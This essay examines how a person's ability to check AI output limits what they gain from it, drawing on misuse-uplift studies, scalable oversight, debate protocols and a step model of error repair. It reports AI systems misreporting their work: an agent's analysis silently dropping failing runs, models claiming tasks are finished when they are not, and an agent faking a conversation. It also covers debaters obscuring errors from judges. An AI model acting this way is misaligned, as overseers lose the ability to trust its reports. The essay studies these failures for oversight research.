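# Verification ability as the limit on who gains from AI assistance

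## Two kinds of user who cannot check an AI's answer

Verification means using judgement, tests or proof to find out whether an answer, plan or program from an artificial intelligence (AI) is correct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes get these wrong. Verification ability is how reliably a person can tell correct output from incorrect with the tools and time they have. Limited verification ability may hold back two very different kinds of user: someone without training who wants an AI's help to cause serious harm, and someone whose job is to supervise an AI that is better at the work than they are.

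Two hypothetical cases show what these users have in common. A small shop owner who knows little about computers asks a chatbot how to move the customer records to a new machine. The chatbot confidently gives a ten-step plan. Nine steps are sound, but the sixth erases the old disk before anyone has checked the copy, which turns out not to work. At an AI company, the head of a safety team asks an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) to test whether a new system behaves well. The agent's thirty-page report concludes that it does. However, one line of the analysis code discards every test run that crashed, and the system misbehaved in exactly those runs. The team head finds the report clear and approves the release.

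Both people read carefully and saw nothing odd. A technician would have noticed the error in the sixth step within seconds. The error in the report is harder to find, because it requires reading the code or rerunning the analysis, and the head of the team may have neither the skill nor the time. Each error is a critical failure, meaning that it would by itself make the whole plan fail.

A Florida man who sued OpenAI in July 2026 describes a position something like the shopkeeper's. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people who, like the supervisor, were checking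 an agent's work. Participants who read the usual long log of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

### The claim and its premises

The argument that joins the two cases has four steps.

1. AI output mixes right and wrong, and the wrong parts look much like the right ones.
2. From a given piece of output, the user gains only if somebody catches the wrong parts or the wrong parts do not matter.
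3. Catching them takes knowledge that the user lacks.
4. So the gains go mainly to people who can check.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and report that they have finished when they have not. These faults turn up mostly on harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do safety research, argues that such errors are to be expected because optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Roughly, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If that is right, a simple error rate understates the problem an overseer faces.

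Whether an error matters depends on the task. A wrong date in a draft speech does little harm, but some plans fail if any step is wrong. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole plan will be right only about 36% of the time. The argument also has a gap, because its second premise applies to single outputs and not to averages. A person who cannot check anything and accepts every answer will be right as often as the model is. If the model is right more often than the person would have been, the person gains without checking anything.

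The premise about knowledge is the most open to exceptions. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, acknowledges that some checks are easy, and that in those cases overseeing takes less effort than doing the work. But deciding whether growth is exponential or logistic, or whether a step in a proof is valid and not merely plausible, takes roughly the same competence as doing the work, and often more. The paper cites 2003 research by Selden and Selden on undergraduates who judged whether a purported proof proved its theorem. Their accuracy could be poor, and they might rely on format, symbols or apparent authority instead of the logic.

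People who cannot check an AI's answers may still gain from using it, but they gain less than others do from the same model, and least where a single hidden error is fatal.

Such a person can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting AI answers that are wrong, as the shopkeeper and the head of the safety team both did. Under-reliance is rejecting AI answers that are right, which is equally a failure of checking but does less visible damage. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, suspect that poor habits of reliance partly explain why novices working with models often scored below the models working alone. In their study, participants who more often accepted the model's answer in place of their own judgement tended to score better. Telling people to be more sceptical therefore helps only those who can tell which answers to doubt.

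If the claim holds, novices should gain little on tasks where one error ruins the result and no easy test reveals it, but a good deal where mistakes show up at once, as when a program fails to run. Experts should get more use out of the same answers because they throw out the bad ones, but they also have less to gain because they start closer to the right answer. People in between might therefore benefit most. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) similarly suggest that in biology, users with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the output, while specialists in the exact field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They do not report a test of this possibility.

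Tao An takes a similar view of office and software work in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025), calling the judging of quality "the critical bottleneck". An describes a software architect who corrects flawed AI-written code within seconds, while a novice deploys it as is. An expects AI to narrow the gap between strong and weak workers on routine tasks and to widen it on complex ones. The evidence for the predicted widening is thin, consisting of informal observation of some ten to twenty colleagues at one company, which An treats as a source of hypotheses.

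The prediction differs for overseers, who mainly want assurance. As a model's work moves beyond what an overseer can judge, the overseer's approval should be weaker evidence that the work is correct. It would show only that the work looks right to the overseer.

### Two literatures about people who know less than the model

Researchers who study misuse risk ask whether AI could help people do serious harm that they could not otherwise do. Their main measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone. The comparison with the internet is essential because much technical information is already online, and a model that only repeats it adds little. Zhang and colleagues use "uplift" in this sense. Chan and colleagues define capability uplift more loosely, as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for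 human expertise. A model could score highly on that definition while barely improving its users' performance.

Misuse researchers have mostly studied novices, people with little or no training in the field of the task. One reason is that untrained people outnumber trained ones, so if the wish to cause mass harm is about equally rare in both groups, most people who have it will be untrained. Lack of expertise has so far held these people back, and an AI that supplied it would let more of them make a serious attempt. Critics of the focus on novices point out that people with partial training need less help and may become dangerous sooner. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

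Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to misuse in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices. They write that experts can evaluate a model's suggestions critically and discard the incorrect ones, while novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete response, or to think of the next question. They propose this as one possible reason why models that do well on biology tests may help novices less than their scores would lead us to expect.

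The other literature concerns scalable oversight, the search for methods that let overseers judge AI work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most skills relevant to the task. The problem assumes an overseer who knows less than the model, which made it hard to study in 2022, when no model was broadly better than people. Bowman and colleagues therefore proposed using tasks that specialists can do but that neither current models nor unaided non-specialists can. A non-specialist works with an unreliable model, standing in for the future overseer, and researchers check the pair's answers against the specialists'.

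The case of an overseer who cannot check a model's answers is less hypothetical now. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, while virologists answering in their own areas scored 22.1%. Zhang and colleagues, in a study of novices and misuse, remark that even human experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably, which is the same problem overseers face.

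*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, an essay on handing AI systems the work of making AI safe, gives the fullest account of an overseer who cannot check an AI's work. It uses the example of a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client that ignorant cannot tell an expert from a charlatan, or a good result from one that merely looks good. Trial and error stops working because the client does not learn that anything has failed. The same ignorance can also affect a model's training, since developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot recognise expert work cannot reliably reward it.

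A reply to the essay objects that validating an idea is easier than inventing it, so even a fairly ignorant client gets some value from an expert. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He is hopeful about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and sees the serious difficulty in conceptual work that can't be evaluated in either way.

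An overseer can have the knowledge to check an AI's work but not the time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. An overseer who could check any one page but has ten thousand to approve is in practice in the same position as one who cannot understand them. The definition of verification ability therefore includes time and tools as well as knowledge.

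The four-step argument combines these two literatures. Hong and colleagues describe the novice who cannot recognise a wrong answer, and the outsourcing essay describes the client who cannot recognise a bad result. Work on the economics of AI makes more general claims. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a formal model in which AI can make workers who verify well more valuable to their institution and others less so. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They argue that human capacity to validate results becomes the scarce resource as the cost of having machines do the work falls, and that growth depends on this capacity. They also connect this to AI safety, because companies find it profitable to deploy work that nobody has verified, and output that departs from what people intended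 accumulates unseen.

Researchers who study AI misuse and those who study oversight run much the same experiment. They give a non-expert an unreliable model and a question whose answer the experimenters already know. Oversight researchers hope the non-expert will answer correctly with the model's help, while misuse researchers would be relieved to see them fail.

### Three other explanations for a small gain

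When people with AI do poorly, a failure to check is only one of the possible causes.

Elicitation means getting the best help a model can give by asking well and following up. A novice may ask a vague question and get a vague reply, so there is no wrong answer worth catching. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices with models. Poor elicitation could explain this, but so could novices rejecting good answers. Poor elicitation would be the likelier explanation if the model answered correctly when a skilled person asked, but never gave the correct answer in the novice's conversation.

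Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on how to test models for dangerous abilities, compares laboratory work to baking. A cook's oven and timing always differ a little from those of the person who wrote the recipe, so the cook has to adapt. A cook can know that a recipe is perfect and still produce a flat cake. Evidence of this limit would be people who recognise that their instructions are correct but fail when they carry them out.

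The last rival explanation is that the model is unreliable. If it cannot produce a right answer, a user with better judgement wastes less effort but still does not get a right answer from it. Evidence that experts also fail when they depend on the same model would support this explanation, as would evidence that a better model improves results for users whose skill has not changed.

These causes are hard to separate because the same training contributes to several of them. Someone who has studied a subject asks better questions about it, spots more errors and is usually better at the practical work. Chan and colleagues predict that people with some university biology will gain more than novices, and they cite both precise questions and the evaluation of answers as reasons. A higher score among such people could come from either, so comparing experts with novices cannot show which is responsible.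 A cleaner test holds the answers fixed. Experimenters can show people right and wrong answers from the same model and record which ones they accept, or they can tell half the participants, reliably, whether each answer is right. If that information alone improves people's results, with the model, the questions and the practical work unchanged, then difficulty checking answers was limiting what they gained.

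## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, because the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Solving the same puzzle can take an hour, because the solver has to try many candidates and abandon most of them. The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a correct answer and checking one. Where the gap is wide, people who could never have produced an answer may still know enough to tell whether an AI's answer is correct.

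The gap can be far wider than in sudoku. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. A computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. Much internet encryption depends on this difference.

Computer scientists make the idea precise with two classes of yes-or-no question. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a fairly short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, NP includes the question "Does this sudoku have a solution?", asked about boards of any size, and the filled-in grid is the certificate. Most computer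 scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. The definition guarantees a certificate only for "yes", so there may be no short way to show that a puzzle has no solution.

A certificate helps only someone who can check it. A person who does not know the rules of sudoku cannot tell a correct grid from one with two digits swapped. Complexity theorists count the steps in a check and assume the checker knows which steps to carry out, which is often uncertain when the checker is a human user.

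### The Jacobian counterexample

An AI-assisted discovery of July 2026 shows how much easier checking an answer can be than producing it in serious mathematics. It concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939 about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant is a quantity calculated from a map's rates of change. Wherever it is not zero, the map is reversible close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the entire map.

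Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The check is to confirm that the determinant equals −2 everywhere and that two different points map to the same point. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls the first part a tedious but simple calculus exercise. The second part takes only arithmetic. At (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map therefore has no inverse, because (−1/4, 0, 0) could have come from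 either point.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called the verification extremely quick and thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. For a typical map of this kind, the determinant has about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, all of which must cancel, and there are far fewer coefficients to adjust. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the result with a program that checks proofs (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

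A student who has taken multivariable calculus can do the whole check, and school algebra is enough for the second part. Neither part requires trusting the source. This mattered when Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture, and Claude replied that it was still open and that nobody had found a counterexample. That reply was misleading, but anyone with the formulas and some calculus could have found out the truth. Someone who knew only arithmetic would see that two sums were equal but wouldn't know that this settled anything.

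Claimed proofs of the same conjecture were much harder to check than the counterexample, which a student can confirm in an afternoon. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* reports at least five published proofs that were wrong. In a message that Agol (2004) forwarded in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, the mathematician Mel Hochster announced a proof of the two-variable case. He had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail and wrote, "It is correct." He was wrong, and MathWorld still lists that case as open. How much easier an answer is to check than to produce therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the question.

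### How far the gap extends beyond mathematics

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most of human life. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers can judge their staff's work in far less time than it took to do, and if they could not, promotions and firings would be close to random.

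Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the conference rejects most submissions, so two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would also agree more than half the time. Agreement also does not show that the committees chose the sound papers, and Leike claims only that they can judge what gets into NeurIPS.

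Leike also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. A reviewer who won't run a piece of code because it might do damage may find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw in it.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, turned the gap into a prediction about which tasks AI will master first. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The best tasks for training meet five conditions:

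1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Developers can check many solutions at once.
4. The check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Developers can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

The reasoning behind Wei's law is that a model learns most when it can make many attempts and get a clear signal on each. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the tests researchers have set it, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But Wei also notes that a test that failed those conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so AI's success on these tests doesn't show how well it does on tasks that are hard to check. Leike's later post *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards of success and made little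 progress. They do not know why, so their experience is consistent with Wei's law but doesn't confirm it.

Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei observes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a program. But the developer who trains a model with an answer key does not pass the key on to users, so the model can become very good at a task that its users cannot check. If Wei is right, models will improve most slowly on the tasks that nobody can check easily, which leaves users most exposed to errors there.

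### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking is generally easier than solving, which he thinks rests on a biased sample. He points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from NP can't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

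Wentworth gives everyday cases where checking is hard in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post about his disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Someone who hires a contractor to write software can't easily tell whether the code is secure. If a one-off product with a hundred parts fails, a worker who made one of them may never learn whether that part caused the failure.

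Several commenters replied that the example of checking whether a program stops compares unlike things. In complexity theory, whoever gives the answer also supplies a proof, and the checker can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem to the checker to obviously stop but don't. Another reply was that people delegate constantly and get far more than they could make themselves. This seems right up to a point, since a refrigerator with flaws its owner never notices still keeps food cold.

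Much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions: how much easier an answer is to check than to produce, and whether a particular person is able to check it. Whether that person gains from AI assistance depends on the second question. For example, checking a proof may be a hundred times easier than finding it and still be far beyond a novice.

Finding a security hole in a program is hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually much easier. Building on this observation, Leike (2023) proposes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that one model look for bugs in another model's code while a human checks each reported bug. One confirmed error can prove that a plan is bad, but a person relying on the plan wants to know that it has no fatal error, which no single piece of evidence can prove. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objected that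 a model's reliability in pointing out problems is no reason to believe it when it reports none.

### How questions and opponents can help a weak checker

A checker who can ask questions can verify more than a checker who only reads an answer. Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look identical to him, and he doubts that his friend can tell them apart by colour. He shows his friend the pens, puts them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. He repeats this twenty times. A friend who was guessing would have about one chance in a million of being right every time. If the friend is always right, the man becomes confident that the pens differ, although he still cannot see the difference.

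Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. Around 1990 they proved that a polynomial-time checker who asks random questions can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more. The result holds even if the party answering has unlimited computing power and lies. A member of the audience at Leike's talk compared the method to forcing Pinocchio into ever larger lies. He or she added that it works by translating the problem into polynomials, and that it was hard to think of an equivalent for ordinary arguments.

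Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested using an opponent in place of random questions. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One of their examples is counting the primes below a very large number, such as 2¹⁰⁰. The first debater, Alice, states the total for the whole range and for its lower and upper halves, and the judge checks that the halves add up. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After a hundred rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done only some addition and one primality test, although the range holds about 10³⁰ numbers.

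By this kind of argument, Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE question by watching a debate. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, a formally stated question, and a judge who makes no mistakes about the small claim at the end. For the result to apply to real debates, lying must also be harder than refuting a lie, which they say researchers must test case by case. They present the mathematics as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need look at only a few places in the transcript. The number grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number. In theory, this would help an overseer who knows enough to check an answer but lacks the time.

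*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a debate might look like for software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step, then to a library that the step uses, and finally to which version of the library the company has installed. The judge looks up the version without reading the rest of the code. This saves an expert a great deal of work, but a novice might not know how to look up the version, and so could not answer even this smaller question.

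Debate has a more serious weakness when the debaters' computing power is limited. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its divisors. Alice splits her claim into two parts, that no divisor lies in the lower half of the possible range and that none lies in the upper half. Bob knows that at least one part is false but not which, and finding out may be practically impossible. If he guesses at every round, he will almost certainly lose. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater divides an easy question into hard ones so that nobody can locate the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit a 2020 write-up by Beth Barnes with identifying the problem, and note that it also arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

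*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) offers one solution, which guarantees that the debater arguing for the truth can win with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could judge. For software, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own solution is prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then argue that one of his estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the prime-number case, Alice might divide the possible divisors into a thousand ranges and claim that each contains no divisor. Bob could give every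 claim a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she cannot show that any one estimate is wrong.

This protection excludes some true arguments. If the number really were prime, each of the thousand claims would be certain, and the conclusion would depend on the difference between 99.9% and 100%. The proof that an honest Alice can win requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. She must also be able to divide the problem into parts that she can solve. An honest Bob needs no such condition to win on average against a dishonest Alice, and his computing power need not be much greater than hers. When the conditions fail, the method rejects good answers instead of accepting bad ones, so it errs towards under-reliance. Long plans in which any one mistake is fatal may often be unstable in this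 sense, and those are the plans that most need checking. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed.

### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

People have long paid for work they cannot check. Economists call a product or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repairs are the standard example. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether the part the mechanic replaced was faulty. A patient who recovers after a treatment doesn't know whether they would have recovered without it. The seller can do too much, do too little, or charge for work they didn't do.

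Quality may collapse when buyers cannot check a product and regulation is weak. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* cites nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient their makers claim. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to check, so they judge the pills by how they feel after taking them.

Markets and governments have several remedies. Buyers can get a second opinion from another expert. Separating diagnosis from treatment removes the motive to recommend unnecessary work. Warranties make the seller pay for failures, if the failures show. Licences and lawsuits threaten sellers with a loss if someone eventually discovers bad work. These remedies supply somebody else who can check, or give the seller a reason to do the work properly, but they don't make the buyer any better at checking.

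A second opinion is the easiest check to reproduce with AI, since a user can put the same question to another model. It helps only if the two models make different mistakes. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* warns that closely related models may share errors of judgement, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### What a non-expert can check

For a person without training, tasks fall into four groups according to how that person could discover a wrong answer.

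| Group | Examples | How a non-expert could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evident on use | Whether a website opens; who won a game of Go | By using the result or counting the score |
| Testable at a cost | Whether a copied disk is readable; what a supplement contains | By running or paying for a test before relying on the answer |
| Checkable only by experts | Whether a long proof is valid; whether code is secure | By finding an expert, who may also miss the error |
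| Checkable by no one yet | Whether a safety method will work on AI far more capable than today's | Only from what happens later |

In the second group, checking depends on when it is done. The shopkeeper whose ten-step plan erased the old disk could have tested the copy without any expertise, but only before the sixth step.

Some aspects of a single piece of AI output are often harder to check than others. Anyone can see that an online shop built by an AI loads and takes orders. Checking whether it charges the right tax on unusual purchases takes deliberate testing, and judging whether it protects customers' card details takes a security specialist. Nobody can rule out a kind of weakness that no one has thought of yet. A novice who sees that the shop works may take this as evidence that everything else is sound.

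Tasks also move between groups when someone finds a better way to check them. Before July 2026, settling the Jacobian conjecture in three variables seemed likely to take a long argument that only specialists could follow. The answer turned out to be three formulas and two points, which a calculus student can check.

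## How checking ability changes the gain, and where misusers and overseers differ

How much a person gains by being able to check depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how many things it has to get right. A small step model shows the relation. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience, and it has three quantities:

- k is the number of steps in the task, all of which must be right.
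- r is the chance that the AI gets any one step right.
- c is the chance that the user catches and repairs a step that the AI got wrong.

A step stays wrong only if the AI gets it wrong and the user fails to repair it, which happens with probability (1 − r)(1 − c). If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))ᵏ. For a task of twenty steps, this gives:

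| Chance that the AI gets a step right | User repairs no errors (c = 0) | User repairs four errors in five (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.80 | 1% | 44% |
| r = 0.95 | 36% | 82% |
| r = 0.999 | 98% | nearly 100% |

With the least reliable AI in the table, a user who can check its work is nearly forty times as likely to succeed as one who can't. With the most reliable one, checking makes almost no difference. If the AI is too unreliable, even a user who can check will usually fail. At r = 0.5, the same checker succeeds only 12% of the time. Checking raises the success rate by the most percentage points when r is about 0.90.

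Whether an AI counts as very reliable depends on the length of the task. Over 1,000 steps, even r = 0.999 gives only a 37% chance of success without checking, and a user who repairs four errors in five raises that to 82%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an AI that gets 99% of steps right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. With the same rate of repair, the chance doesn't fall below even until about 347 steps, five times as many. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives a related result, that small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. If people respond to better AI by giving it longer tasks, checking will keep much of its value.

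The formula assumes that the user never changes a right step into a wrong one. If the user does this to one right step in a hundred, success at r = 0.80 falls from 44% to 37%, still far above the 1% without checking. At r = 0.999, success falls to 81%, well below the 98% without checking, so a moderately good checker can worsen the results of a very reliable AI.

Real agents do not make errors at a constant rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model's success on short tasks implied that it would complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The strongest models in the study held up much better. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats a constant failure rate as a baseline for measuring such departures,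 and the step model is best read the same way.

The quantity c covers both noticing an error and undoing it, and agents often notice errors without undoing them. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed it. The sample contains only failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents repair errors in runs that succeed.

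A human reader would have caught some errors of this kind at a glance. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### When accepting every answer is best

Suppose an AI answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and a novice working alone answers 10%. If the novice cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and overrides it at random in 30% of cases, the novice scores 45%, with 42 points from the accepted answers and 3 from the novice's own. The novice would score 60% by accepting every answer. Overriding would raise the score above 60% only if the novice were more than thirteen times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

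Recognising a wrong answer helps most when someone can get a better one, so even perfect judgement adds little here. A novice who overrode only the AI's wrong answers would score 64%, because the novice's replacements are right only one time in ten. If the novice could instead ask the AI again, and the second answer were independent of the first, the score would be 84%.

People in experiments often override AI advice too much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 yes-or-no decisions from ten datasets, on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. The person and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time, and when it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they would have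 done better by always following the AI. That would have given them 21 right answers in every 34 or so disagreements, instead of about 17 or 18.

In one of the datasets, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have improved just by taking more of its advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that novices who followed the AI did well overall, although they also accepted more of its errors. Experts sometimes rejected good advice. Zhang and colleagues found that novices in biology also benefited from deferring to AI.

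A user who defers to the AI can't get better results than the AI does. On the twenty-step task with r = 0.80, a user who accepts every step still fails 99% of the time. Deference is also much less useful to an overseer, who wants assurance that the work is good, because an overseer who defers would approve bad work too.

### When trying again replaces judgement

With r = 0.80 and no checking, a twenty-step plan has a 1.15% chance of working. In fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 44%, the same as for a single attempt by the user who repairs four errors in five. If r = 0.95 for both users, four unchecked attempts are enough to match one checked attempt.

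This holds only if the user can easily tell when an attempt has succeeded. Suppose the user relies on a test that passes every sound plan but also passes one in twenty faulty plans. About four in five of the plans that pass will then be faulty, and further attempts do not change that proportion. The attempts must also differ, because if the AI makes the same mistake at the same step every time, fifty attempts are no more useful than one.

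Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling in programming. They had AI models write many programs for each problem, kept those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and ran a much fuller set of tests on them. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some weaker models could not match a stronger model's single attempt, however many attempts they had. When the researchers included a penalty for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero if the penalty was larger than the benefit of a correct program. This ceiling doesn't apply when a proof checker tests the answers, because it never passes a false proof.

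Real-world feedback can therefore replace judgement when it is cheap, quick and clear, but not when each trial takes weeks and gives an ambiguous result.

### One success against few failures

The step model applies to both an overseer and a misuser, meaning someone who seeks an AI's help to cause serious harm. Either is less likely to get a sound result from a single piece of work if they cannot check it. But repetition helps the misuser and hurts the overseer. A misuser with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. An overseer who approves a thousand pieces of work, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a fatal error, has the same 63% chance of letting at least one such error through.

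Few individuals could make a thousand attempts at anything serious, but the arithmetic is the same for a thousand people who each try once. A misuser's inability to check therefore protects the public less than the odds of a single attempt suggest. An overseer's inability to check also does more damage than we would estimate from a single approval.

Some overseers can tolerate more mistakes than others. *Low-stakes alignment*, an essay on training AI to pursue the right objective, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Someone who supervises an AI that writes product descriptions can accept a few bad ones if the average is good, but someone who must decide whether a powerful new AI is safe to release can't accept even a few mistakes.

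### Errors that survive because reviewers miss them

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss. If so, overseers may face worse errors than other users. The paper adds that agents make mistakes no human colleague would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the AI under test what the test is about.

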